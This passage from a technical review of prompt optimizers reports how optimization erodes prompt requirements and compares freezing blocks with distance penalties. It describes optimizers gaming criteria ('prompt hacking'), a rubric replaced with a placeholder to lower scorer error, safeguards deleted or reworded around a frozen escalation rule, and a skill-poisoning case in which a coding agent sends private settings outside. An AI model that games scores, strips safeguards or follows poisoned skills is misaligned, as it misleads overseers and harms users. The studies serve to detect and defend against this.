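The other benchmarks showed nothing similar. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match roughly doubled, from 35.0% to at least 72.0%. Answers stayed within the length limit almost as often as before, and abstention improved by 2.0 to 5.7 points although the search never rewarded it. On IFEval, the seed already scored 90.8% and the optimizers barely changed that, so IFEval provides little evidence on this question.

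### Replies that ran out of room

On HotpotQA, violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a reply with no readable JSON object as violating all three. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 (98.4%) came from such replies.

The experiment limited each reply to 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and every unreadable reply was exactly 200 tokens long. In these replies, the model had restated the question and begun working through the paragraphs, but it reached the limit before writing the JSON. Han and Kim then tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. In the table, net regression is in points, and negative figures mean an improvement.

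| HotpotQA | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable JSON, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable JSON, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations, 200 tokens | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression in citations, 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
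| Net regression in abstention, 200 tokens | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Net regression in abstention, 1,024 tokens | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression in length, 200 tokens | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| Net regression in length, 1,024 tokens | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

With a high enough token limit, the losses in content nearly disappeared, and MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest. At 1,024 tokens, the model wrote "UNANSWERABLE" for 87.8% to 90.4% of the questions that had no answer in the text. In the original result, it did so for 89.3% of them under the seed prompt but only 22.2% to 58.0% under the optimized prompts, and a developer could easily have concluded that optimization had taught the model to guess.

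The 200-token limit also applied during the search, where a cut-off reply scored zero. The new prompts still scored highest, presumably because reasoning made the complete replies correct so much more often. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately.

One requirement did break. The optimized prompts still told the model to output only JSON, but it often wrote its reasoning first. This happened in 25.7% of replies with TextGrad's prompts, 38.9% with GEPA's and 62.2% with MIPROv2's, compared with 2.7% with the seed prompt. The format check didn't reveal this problem because its overall failure rate fell substantially. With the seed prompt, the model had already failed the check on 90.4% of items, mostly by wrapping the JSON in a code fence (a pair of markers that display text as code). A program can easily strip a code fence, but one that expects bare JSON will fail on a paragraph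 of reasoning.

How much this matters to the refund shop depends on its software. If the software can find the JSON inside a longer reply and the limit is generous, customers will notice only a slower answer. Under a tight limit, up to half of them might get no answer. A developer who adopts an optimized prompt should therefore record not only the score but also how many replies end at the limit or contain no readable output.

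Comparing the prompts' wording would have missed the problem. Han and Kim searched the optimized prompts for a key phrase from each requirement and found it in 61 of 63 cases, but in 27 of those 61, the requirement showed regression at the 200-token limit. The search could not detect a new sentence elsewhere in the prompt that weakened or contradicted the requirement.

The experiment is better evidence against large losses than against small ones. Han and Kim estimate that, with so few runs, they could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. Their citation check accepted any title that appeared in the input, so a prompt that made the model cite real but irrelevant paragraphs would have passed. Each search tried at most ten prompts, and a longer search would have more chances to lose a requirement. They used a single task model, and other models may differ in how often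 they reason before the JSON.

### "At least 50" becomes "exactly 65"

A prompt can also drift when an optimizer makes a requirement stricter than the author intended. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses the term "prompt hacking" for optimized prompts that game the evaluation criteria. In one case, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65. In others, it banned words that the original request had allowed.

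Singhal and colleagues took 148 IFEval requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts and optimized each one separately, using the request itself as the seed prompt. They compared TextGrad with their own optimizer, PrefPO. In PrefPO, one model uses written criteria to compare the replies from two versions of a prompt, and another model rewrites the version that lost.

The larger number helps because a model that aims for 65 sentences will still reach 50 if it miscounts by a few, and a reply of 65 sentences meets the original requirement. But the prompt's author can no longer get a reply of 50 sentences, or 120. This may be a sensible trade for a single request, but in a prompt that thousands of people use, it would force the model to pad some replies and cut others. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make replies worse in ways the score does not capture, but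 they did not measure reply quality.

The estimate of how common prompt hacking was comes from GPT-4.1, which read each prompt next to its criteria. The majority of three verdicts decided whether a prompt was flagged. GPT-4.1 flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's, or 31% when PrefPO's rewriting model was also told to make minimal changes. But it also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimizer had changed.

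If the aim is to measure drift, those flags are false alarms, because an untouched request cannot have drifted. The judge raised them because it compared each prompt with the list of criteria and was not given the original request. One request for startup ideas included the sentence "Make sure the response is in English". No criterion covered language, so the judge treated the sentence as a needless restriction. It could also flag an optimized prompt for keeping that sentence.

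The false alarms therefore inflate the other figures too. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, $o$ the share of optimized prompts that the judge flags, and $h$ the share that really contain a hack. If the judge catches every real hack and raises false alarms among the remaining prompts at the same rate as among the originals, then

$$o = h + (1-h)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{o-f}{1-f}$$

With $f=0.128$, the estimate is about 84% for TextGrad, 28% for PrefPO and 21% for PrefPO with minimal changes. The correction hardly affects TextGrad's figure, but it lowers PrefPO's by a quarter and the minimal version's by a third.

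Even these estimates may be too high. TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. The judge was instructed to examine every line, so longer prompts gave it more to flag. But its instructions excluded restrictions on content, so it would have missed some real narrowing. The human raters in the same work scored only qualities such as readability, so nobody checked the judge's verdicts on hacking.

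The gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is so large that TextGrad almost certainly did hack more. The benefit of asking for minimal changes is much less certain, because the difference between 37% and 31% is about nine prompts out of 148, which could easily be chance. With that instruction, 75.7% of requests passed all 20 test runs, compared with 82.4% for ordinary PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad.

### Harmful examples and wrong labels

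An optimizer that learns from real users' requests may also learn from malicious ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested a close relative of prompt optimization, in which an agent saves procedures from finished tasks as text files called skills and loads them in later tasks. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends that person's private settings to an outside address.

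Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates three malicious tasks with three harmless but related ones until the agent has done nine of each, then ends with three harmless tasks in a new session where only the skill files remain. They ran 21 combinations of four agents, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7, and various methods of writing skills.

Agents in all 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 they went on to do harm in the new session. Saving skills made the agents complete more of the harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more of the malicious ones in 17. Someone who ranked the methods by useful work alone would have missed the harm.

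These results don't show that practice alone reduces safety. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. But in a separate test on two of the combinations, harm was already 16.0% before any malicious tasks and rose to 35.3% after the first three, so the low average may not hold for every combination.

The learning signal sometimes penalized safety instead of just leaving it out. EvoSkill, the only method with harm rates above 25% for all four agents, learns from failed tasks, and the experiment counted a refused malicious request as a failure, so EvoSkill treated refusals as problems to fix. But harm didn't require a signal that penalized refusals. AutoSkill, which learns from every task whatever the outcome, still did harm in 14.7% to 29.3% of new-session tasks. For a developer running a prompt optimizer,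 the most direct lesson is to screen the sample tasks, especially if they come from live traffic.

Wrong answers in the sample data can do similar damage without anyone acting maliciously. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an incident from several months of running prompt optimizers in production, mainly for contract review. Human reviewers had marked clauses as violations or not, and a program converted their feedback into labels by searching the records for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labeled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation.

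One agreement lacked tax clauses that were legally required in its jurisdiction, but the faulty program labeled it compliant. When the reviewing model correctly reported the omission, the scorer counted the report as a false positive. To fix this supposed error, the optimizer removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the model worse at reviewing agreements.

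Wahi later classed this as a loss of capability, as distinct from an optimizer exploiting a weakness in the scorer. It also differs from losing an unscored requirement, because the score did measure tax compliance, but with the wrong sign. Any optimizer that worked well would therefore have been pushed toward deleting the rules. Wahi observed the incident in production, without a controlled comparison, and doesn't count the affected rules or contracts, so the report shows that this can happen but not how often.

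A fault in the scoring program can have the same effect. In an early prototype, Wahi was optimizing the prompt of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and the proposer replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was close to the average rating in the reference data, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimizer selected this prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

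### When deleting a requirement pays

The tax rules and the rubric both disappeared because the score rose without them. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured how strongly such a gain affects which requirements survive. They gave agents prompts with four written safeguards, deleted one safeguard at a time, and recorded whether a gate, a rule for accepting or rejecting new versions, accepted the deletion.

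Let $g$ be the average gain in task success from a deletion, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the change from task to task, and $n$ the number of tasks on which the gate compares the two versions. So and colleagues combine these into

$$z=\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},\qquad P_{\text{any gain}}\approx\Phi(z),\qquad P_{\text{significant gain}}\approx\Phi(z-1.645)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first probability is for a gate that accepts any improvement, and the second is for one that requires statistical significance at the 5% level. The table applies the formulas to two invented deletions, with $\sigma=0.5$.

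| Effect of the deletion on task success | Tasks compared | Accepted for any gain | Accepted for a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50% | 5% |
| None | 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 points higher | 25 | 84% | 26% |
| 10 points higher | 100 | 98% | 64% |

If a requirement doesn't affect the score, the gate can accept its deletion by chance, though a significance test mostly prevents this. (The 50% is somewhat too high, because the gate rejects ties.) But if the requirement lowers the score, deleting it produces a real improvement, so more careful measurement only makes the gate more likely to accept the deletion.

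The experiments supported this. In one environment, the safeguards kept an agent from using another person's password, and deleting them hardly affected task success. The gate that accepted any gain let through 48% of the deletions, while the significance test let through 4%. In another environment, an agent had to clear old entries in a simulated computer system within three steps. Running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent completed 30% of the ordinary tasks with all four safeguards in place and 100% with none.

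Across all experiments, the significance test accepted 46 of the 92 deletions that brought a clear gain, but only 9 of the other 292. When So and colleagues made one safeguard lower the score by about 15 points, all six test runs stayed protected with comparisons on 20 tasks, but none did with comparisons on 40.

So and colleagues made these deletions on purpose, so their figures show what happens after a proposer drops a requirement but not how often that happens. Proposers appear to do it rarely. When a model was told to make the prompt cheaper and allowed to rewrite the safeguards, it seldom removed one outright, though it did loosen the checks inside them. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes GEPA runs that combined prompt optimization with training of the task model and limited the proposer to small edits. In those runs, GEPA almost never rewrote the seed prompt. It kept the basic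 role and output format and added advice.

Optimization does not erode every requirement that the score leaves out. A proposer usually keeps a requirement's text unless something prompts a change, and the model usually keeps following a requirement that doesn't hurt its performance. In Han and Kim's experiment, the requirement to list citations did not interfere with the answer, and it survived optimization. The ban on text outside the JSON prevented visible reasoning, which seems to have helped a great deal on HotpotQA, and the model stopped obeying the ban even though it was still in the prompt.

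Optimizers are probably more likely to break requirements that nobody wrote down, because no text in the prompt asks for them. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised exact match on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8% with a prompt that ordered the model to output only the final answer. The model reasoned before responding, so the explanation it used to include added nothing to the score. Dropping it gets the answer sooner to someone who needs nothing else, but leaves a student without the worked solution.

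In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved a small model's rating at tic-tac-toe, but the model's play became less varied. In 200 games against a simple program, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6. This doesn't matter if the only aim is to win, but it would make the model a dull opponent.

The refund shop's owner can use the same reasoning to guess which requirements are at risk. A definite verdict is easier to match against the reference answer, so the ban on promising refunds probably lowers the score. Replying in the customer's own language doesn't lower it, so that behavior will probably continue unless a rewrite meant to fix something else disrupts it. The owner should watch the ban on promises most closely. Making its text uneditable would give up any score gained by changing it. *SPLICE* (2026) tests this loss with a frozen block that was deliberately made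 valuable.

A model may also break a requirement that the optimizer leaves in the prompt. So and colleagues ran unmodified GEPA three times on the prompt with the password safeguards, scoring only task success. GEPA kept every safety rule word for word, but a weaker model misused passwords when given two of the three final prompts.

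## What does it protect to make part of the prompt uneditable?

The refund shop's owner can try to protect the ban on promises by telling the proposer not to change that sentence. The proposer will often comply, but if it rewrites the sentence and the new version scores higher, the optimizer keeps the new version. A stricter method is to have the proposer write only the rest of the prompt and use a program to join the two parts before each test. The sentence then stays the same, no matter how much changing it would raise the score.

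Freezing a sentence guarantees only that its wording stays the same. The task model reads the frozen sentence together with everything the proposer has written around it, and may stop following it. In the main experiment on this question, a frozen rule lost nearly a third of its effect even though its wording didn't change.

### A prompt as a set of blocks

Acharya and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built the optimizer *SPLICE* around this kind of lock. It treats a prompt as $m$ blocks, such as the role, the objective, the examples and the output format. Each block $i$ has a set $\mathcal V_i$ of allowed texts, which always includes the seed's own text. A prompt is one choice from each set, plus an order $\pi$ for the blocks:

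$$x=(v_1,\dots,v_m,\pi),\qquad v_i\in\mathcal V_i$$

A frozen block has only one allowed text, so $|\mathcal V_i|=1$. Suppose the refund prompt has four blocks, the owner freezes the ban on promises and the JSON requirement, and the proposer can write ten versions of each of the other two. If the order of the blocks is also fixed, there are 100 possible prompts, and all of them contain "Never promise a refund". Earlier systems that search for better computer programs also limit what can be edited. FunSearch changes one function inside a fixed program, and AlphaEvolve changes only the passages of code that a user has marked.

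In each round, SPLICE runs its current best prompts on some training tasks, and a critic model lists what to keep and what to repair in each editable block. The proposer reads the whole prompt, including the frozen text, and writes several new versions, each with one block changed or the blocks reordered. SPLICE scores these on a held-out set and keeps the best of the old and new versions. Old versions keep their recorded scores, so the final prompt cannot score below the seed on that set, but this guarantee does not protect requirements that the score doesn't measure.

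Freezing part of a prompt need not limit its performance. SPLICE beat the best published result on four of seven public benchmarks and came within half a point of it on the other three. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 64.4% with the output format frozen, compared with 59.3% for GEPA.

### The price of freezing

Freezing a block rules out every prompt that would have changed it, and some of those might have scored higher. Acharya and colleagues prove a limit on this loss:

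$$F^\star(x_{\text{all}})-F^\star(x_{\text{mut}})\;\le\;\frac1\gamma\sum_{i\ \text{frozen}}\ \max_{v\in\tilde{\mathcal V}_i}\Big[F^\star\big(x^{(0)}[i:=v]\big)-F^\star\big(x^{(0)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F^\star(x)$ is prompt $x$'s average score over all possible tasks, $x_{\text{all}}$ is the best prompt when every block is editable, and $x_{\text{mut}}$ is the best prompt that leaves the frozen blocks unchanged. On the right, $x^{(0)}[i:=v]$ is the seed with block $i$ replaced by text $v$, and $\tilde{\mathcal V}_i$ is the set of texts that block could have if it weren't frozen. The right side is the sum of the largest score gains possible from rewriting each frozen block alone, divided by $\gamma$.

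The number $\gamma$, called the submodularity ratio, measures how much rewrites depend on one another. Suppose two rewrites each add 1 point alone but 4 points together. Their separate gains sum to 2, half of the joint gain, so the ratio for this pair is 0.5. The submodularity ratio is the lowest such ratio among all combinations of rewrites, and it is never above 1. If the owner freezes one block whose best rewrite would add at most 2 points, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, freezing forgoes at most $2/0.5=4$ points. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the limit is 20 points, which is too high to be much use.

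The bound also assumes that the blocks stay in their original order and that rewriting a frozen block wouldn't become more useful after the other blocks improve.

Nobody can yet estimate $\gamma$ for a real prompt. It is a minimum over every combination of possible rewrites, and each combination would need its own test. Testing only a sample would not be enough, because an untested combination may have a lower ratio. The estimate of $\gamma$ would then be too high and the limit too low. The gains on the right-hand side are also unknown, since they depend on rewrites of the frozen block that the proposer never produces.

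The formula is therefore useful mainly as a rule of thumb that freezing a block loses little performance when rewriting it would hardly raise the score. A developer who needs a figure can run the optimizer once with the block frozen and once without, then compare the scores. The developer doesn't have to deploy the prompt from the unfrozen run.

### A rule that costs the optimizer points

Acharya and colleagues also tested a case where freezing part of the prompt should hurt performance. In this task, SST-5, Gemma 3 27B labeled snippets of film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

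They added seven clauses, which they call a contract, to the seed prompt. The clauses set out the permitted labels in a tool schema (a description of the data that a tool accepts) and required a single JSON object with no text around it. They also barred the model from repeating the input, writing out its reasoning or obeying instructions hidden in a review. The most important clause was a business rule called POLICY-1: "If the snippet mentions 'film' or 'movie', do not classify it." For those snippets, the model had to return the label ESCALATE so that a person could review them.

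POLICY-1 applied to 26% of the snippets. The score counted only correct sentiment labels, so every escalation scored zero, and a perfect classifier that followed the rule could score at most 74%. A separate measure, hidden from the optimizer, gave credit for escalating when the rule required it and for the correct label otherwise. Escalating every snippet would score only 26% on this measure.

The rule was easy enough for the model to follow. Under the seed prompt, it escalated 96.5% of the test snippets that required escalation. A missed escalation looks like a valid answer, so a format check would not catch it.

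The same optimizer then ran three times under each of four conditions. The contract was either frozen, editable block by block, part of one long editable text (which is how most optimizers treat a prompt), or editable with an added instruction not to edit it. The table's columns on the rule's text cover every version each search tested. The last two columns show the final prompts' results on 2,210 new snippets.

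| Contract | Rule unchanged | Rule reworded | Rule deleted | Score | Accuracy counting the rule | Escalated when required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 0% | 0% | 49.3% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| Editable blocks | 1.8% | 31.8% | 66.4% | 59.8% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| One editable text | 11.8% | 84.9% | 3.2% | 59.4% | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Editable, "do not edit" | 27.2% | 72.8% | 0% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

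Without the lock, the optimizer raised its score by about 10 points but lost about 17 points on the measure that counts the rule. The editable prompts were hardly better at judging sentiment, with accuracy of about 56.2% on snippets outside the rule, compared with 55.5% when the contract was frozen.

The proposer obeyed the instruction not to edit the rule only in that it didn't delete it. It reworded the rule in most versions, and the final prompts led to almost no escalations. In Kim and colleagues' audit of image prompts, proposers that were told to preserve the meaning nearly always did, but the score rewarded them for doing so. Such an instruction seems to work when the score also rewards following it, which is when the developer has the least need for it.

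No search changed the other six clauses in any version. Some of these clauses, such as the ban on written reasoning, raised accuracy when the model followed them. This fits So and colleagues' finding that a gate allows a safeguard to be deleted mostly when the deletion brings a clear gain.

Rough arithmetic confirms that disobedience accounts for the difference in score. Assume that the model labels 60% of snippets correctly. With the contract frozen, it escalated 66.8% of the 26% of snippets that the rule covers. If it had labeled them instead, the score would have risen by

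$$0.26\times0.668\times0.60\approx0.104$$

or 10.4 points. The observed gap between the frozen contract and the editable blocks was 10.5.

The same calculation gives a likely reason why compliance fell from 96.5% to 66.8% even though the rule was frozen. The rule would lower the score by about 15 points at the seed's level of compliance, but only by about 10 at 66.8%. The optimizer could therefore gain nearly 5 points by surrounding the rule with text that made the model follow it less often. Acharya and colleagues also think the neighboring blocks partly overrode the rule, since only those blocks had changed, but they did not identify which edits were responsible. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the experiment used only three runs, one task and one model, and compliance varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

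Freezing the contract was much better than leaving it editable, but it was probably worse than not optimizing at all. In a related experiment, a seed prompt without the contract labeled 56.2% of test snippets correctly. If the seed with the contract did equally well on the snippets it was supposed to label, its accuracy counting the rule was about $0.737\times0.562+0.263\times0.965$, or 67%, compared with 58.5% for the prompt optimized with a frozen contract. Freezing the text cannot make up for a score that rewards the optimizer for getting around it. Acharya and colleagues made the score perverse on purpose, though, so most developers will face a weaker version of this problem.

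### How frozen text loses its force

It is not yet known which edits to the surrounding text weaken a frozen rule. Research on prompts in general suggests several possibilities, but its experiments did not involve a frozen block inside an optimizer.

The simplest is a direct conflict. If a neighboring block tells the model to give every snippet one of the five labels, the model can't obey both that and POLICY-1. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested such conflicts by giving five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas with no rule about which took priority. The models could recognize the conflict when asked directly. While doing the task, they often didn't mention it and frequently favored one persona. Even apparent compromises could lean to one side. A developer who reads only the replies may therefore never learn that two parts of the prompt conflict.

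More conflicts elsewhere in the prompt may not make this much worse. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) raised the number of conflicts among eight instructions from one to three. The share of cases in which models chose the instruction under study fell by 1 to 9 points in three model families, but all three results were compatible with no change.

A developer can add a sentence to the frozen block saying that the block overrides everything else. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites several papers in which explicit priorities made models more consistent. It also cites cases where models violated constraints despite being explicitly told not to, or followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. Adding the sentence takes little effort and is worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

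A neighboring block can also add an exception, which is harder to notice than a contradiction. The reassuring rewrite of the refund prompt did this in one sentence. A harmless case appears in the prompt that SPLICE produced for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The output-format block kept its instruction to think step by step, but a neighboring block limited the reasoning to fewer than 15 sentences and ruled out restarting a calculation. The limit may well have helped, but it changed what the untouched instruction meant in practice. The evidence for this mechanism is a set of examples like these and does not include an experiment that adds exceptions and measures the effect.

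More experiments have tested the effect of a rule's position. When the neighboring blocks grow, a rule near the end of a short prompt may end up in the middle of a long one. SPLICE's proposer can also move a frozen block unless the developer fixes the order. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments on instruction position. In one, repeating all the requirements that had accumulated over conversations of up to 20 turns at the end of the input raised the share that models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The best position differs by model, since some follow the early items in a list more reliably and others the late ones. It therefore makes sense to freeze a rule's position along with its wording, and to try adding a second frozen copy at the end.

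The last possibility is that the model overlooks a rule because the prompt contains many others. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) says that compliance falls as instructions accumulate, and describes this result as robust and repeatedly replicated. To measure the effect cleanly, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules that each replaced one word with another in meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is old and small, and rules in a real prompt are less uniform, so these numbers are not a limit for today's prompts.

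Average compliance with individual instructions can hide failures to follow all of them. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the share of replies that followed every instruction fell steadily as the number of instructions grew, even where the success rate for each instruction stayed fairly stable. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the decline to instructions that are hard to satisfy together without contradicting each other. Its example prompt limits a reply's total length, the number of sentences and the length of each sentence. Any two of these limits are easier to meet than all three. An optimizer that adds a page of advice may introduce many instructions that are hard to satisfy alongside those in a frozen block.

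However, adding instructions does not always make a model less likely to follow a particular one. *Position, Role or Label?* found that going from two instructions to twelve made Qwen 3.5 models choose the instruction under study 17.6 points less often, but had no clear effect on Qwen 3 or gpt-oss. The type of rule also matters. In an experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow format rules while doing a demanding task. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a reply and hardly at all for prohibitions. This suggests that the ban on promising refunds may hold up better than a rule requiring a citation at the end.

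Crowding alone probably does not explain the 30-point fall in escalations. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o still met 85.0% of requirements when a prompt contained 19 of them. A conflict or an exception seems more likely, because the score rewarded any text that made the model label a snippet it should have escalated. A developer can look for the cause by restoring the neighboring blocks to their seed text one at a time and measuring compliance after each change. This takes four tests for a prompt with four editable blocks, though it can miss an effect that depends on two blocks together.

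### Locking text in current tools

Current tools let developers lock text, but usually only a whole unit at a time. DSPy, a library for building programs out of several language-model calls, includes optimizers for their prompts. Its *Modules* page documents a flag called `_compiled`. When the flag is true for a part of the program, the optimizer skips everything adjustable in that part, including its instructions and examples. The optimizers normally set the flag when they finish, so that a later run on a larger program doesn't change the finished part.

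The flag is too coarse to protect one paragraph inside a longer instruction. But DSPy's optimizers can access only the attributes that DSPy marks as parameters, which excludes ordinary Python attributes. A developer can therefore store the paragraph in an ordinary attribute and pass it to the model as an input with every request.

In TextGrad, each piece of text is a variable with a setting called `requires_grad`. The setting is true by default, which leaves the text editable, and a developer locks the text by changing it to false. The introductory example in TextGrad's documentation locks the question and the reference answer but leaves the system prompt editable as a single variable. To lock only part of a system prompt, the developer has to split it into several variables, which TextGrad can then concatenate or insert into a template.

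TextGrad also accepts written constraints, which, according to its documentation, it adds to the prompt for the model that does the rewriting. They are requests that the model can ignore, like the "do not edit" instruction in the POLICY-1 experiment.

Google Cloud's commercial service, *Data-driven prompt optimizer*, offers something similar. A developer puts a variable in the system instructions and supplies its text in a separate field called `PLACEHOLDER_TO_VALUE`, which the service does not optimize. The developer should still check that the variable appears in the finished instructions, because a rewrite that dropped it would also remove all the protected text.

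The same idea works with almost any optimizer. The developer removes the protected text from the prompt, lets the optimizer rewrite the rest, and has the scoring program put the protected text back before each test. If the text were restored only at the end, the search would have tested every version without it. The proposer should also be able to read the protected text, because otherwise its rewrites may contradict that text.

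After optimization, a simple program can confirm that the protected text is present and unchanged. This check catches faults in the setup, but it can't detect whether the model still follows the text. In Han and Kim's experiment, nearly all key phrases survived, even for requirements that the model had begun to violate.

### What to freeze, and what if it is wrong?

The best passages to freeze are those whose exact wording matters outside the model, such as a tool schema, a legally required notice or a format that other software reads. Prohibitions that lower the score are also worth freezing, because an optimizer is most likely to remove them.

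Freezing clauses that don't affect the score protects them from accidental deletion and does little to limit score gains. Advice on how to do the task should stay editable, since much of the improvement comes from rewriting it. A developer can limit how much the optimizer changes text that falls between these two kinds, instead of forbidding every change.

In the refund prompt, the owner would freeze the ban on promises and the citation and JSON requirements, and leave the task description editable. The proposer could still add the useful correction about counting the 30-day limit from delivery.

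Before freezing a clause, the owner should check that the model follows it. Acharya and colleagues also tried a clause that told the model to abstain when uncertain, but the model didn't follow it. Freezing a clause like that preserves only its wording. The owner should check again when changing models, because wording that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one, and the optimizer can't adapt a frozen clause.

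A frozen mistake can do more damage than an editable one. Suppose the shop's 30 days start at delivery, but the owner wrote in the seed prompt that they start at purchase and froze that sentence. If 8% of customers' questions depend on the difference, correcting the sentence could raise the score by up to 8 points. With $\gamma=0.5$, the bound on the loss from freezing it would be 16 points.

The proposer would get those failures as feedback but could edit only other blocks, for example by adding "Count from the day of delivery". The prompt would then contain both rules. The model might follow either one without mentioning the conflict, and the owner might trust the wrong one because it is frozen.

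If the proposer keeps writing text that contradicts a frozen block, somebody should find out why. The block may be wrong, as in this example, or the score may be wrong. In the contract-review system that Wahi described, faulty labels led the optimizer to delete correct tax rules. A lock would have kept the rules in the prompt, and the optimizer's repeated attempts to work around them could have led someone to the faulty labels.

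Some rules can be enforced in code, without relying on the prompt. POLICY-1 applies whenever a snippet contains one of two words, so a few lines of code could send those snippets to a person before the model reads them. A parser can reject a reply that isn't valid JSON. The ban on promising refunds is harder to enforce in code, because a promise can be worded in many ways. The owner can freeze the sentence that states the ban, but must still test whether the assistant promises refunds.

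## Does penalizing distance from the seed prompt keep its meaning?

A distance penalty is a milder restriction than freezing. The optimizer may change any sentence, but it pays for moving away from a reference text, usually the seed. In the simplest version, it looks for the prompt $p$ that maximizes

$$\hat J(p)-\lambda\,d(p,p_0)$$

where $\hat J(p)$ is the average score, $p_0$ is the seed, $d$ is a distance between the two texts and $\lambda$ is the price of distance. Some methods set a hard limit instead and reject any prompt with $d(p,p_0)>\delta$.

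A penalty can stop an optimizer from dropping a requirement by accident. Suppose the refund shop's owner uses edit distance with $\lambda=0.2$. Deleting the 12-word sentence about citing the policy changes 12 of the prompt's 32 words, so the penalty lowers its score by 7.5 points. If the deletion doesn't otherwise affect the score, then by the formula from *Masked Erosion*, with 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.5, a gate that accepts any gain would accept the deletion half the time without the penalty and about 7% of the time with it.

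The penalty depends on how many words change, regardless of how much they matter. Deleting "Never" from "Never promise a refund" adds a penalty of only 0.6 points. The gate would still accept that deletion about 45% of the time if it didn't affect the score, and more often if it raised the score, as it probably would in practice.

Several optimizers have scored higher with some form of distance limit than without one. But these experiments mostly measured success at the task, so they provide little evidence about whether the optimized prompts kept the seed's other requirements.

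### Limits on the wording

Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, treat an edit limit as the counterpart of a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. Their optimizer, GPO, tells the proposer how many words it may change in the current prompt. The number shrinks along a cosine curve to about 20% of its maximum. For a run whose rounds are numbered from 0 to $T$, a schedule of this kind is

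$$L_t=L_{\max}\left[0.6+0.4\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

With a maximum of 50 words, the limit is 50 in the first round, 30 halfway through and 10 in the last.

The table gives accuracy on four reasoning tasks for three pairs of models.

| Limit on changed words | GPT-3.5 rewrites for Llama 2 | GPT-4 rewrites for Llama 2 | GPT-4 rewrites for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
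| Fixed | 43.1% | 43.7% | 66.9% |
| Shrinking (cosine) | 43.8% | 45.0% | 67.8% |
| Shrinking, after a gradual increase at the start | 41.3% | 43.1% | 66.4% |

The shrinking limit added between 1 and 2 points. Starting with a tight limit and loosening it over the first few steps removed the gain, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the need for wide exploration early in the search. This is awkward for a developer who wants to protect the seed, because the early rewrites are the ones made directly from it.

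The limit is also only a request, so a proposer can exceed it, just as proposers in the POLICY-1 experiment reworded the rule they had been told not to edit. A developer can enforce the limit with a program that counts the changed words and rejects any candidate that exceeds it. All of these models are old, and a newer proposer would probably keep to the limit more closely.

POaaS, introduced by Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, does check the distance in code. It sits between a user and a small language model and repairs each request before the model answers. One component fixes typing errors, another rephrases unclear text and a third adds background facts. POaaS measures how far each repaired request $x'$ has moved from the original $x$ with

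$$D(x,x')=1-\left(0.5\,S_{\text{seq}}+0.3\,S_{\text{jac}}+0.2\,S_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

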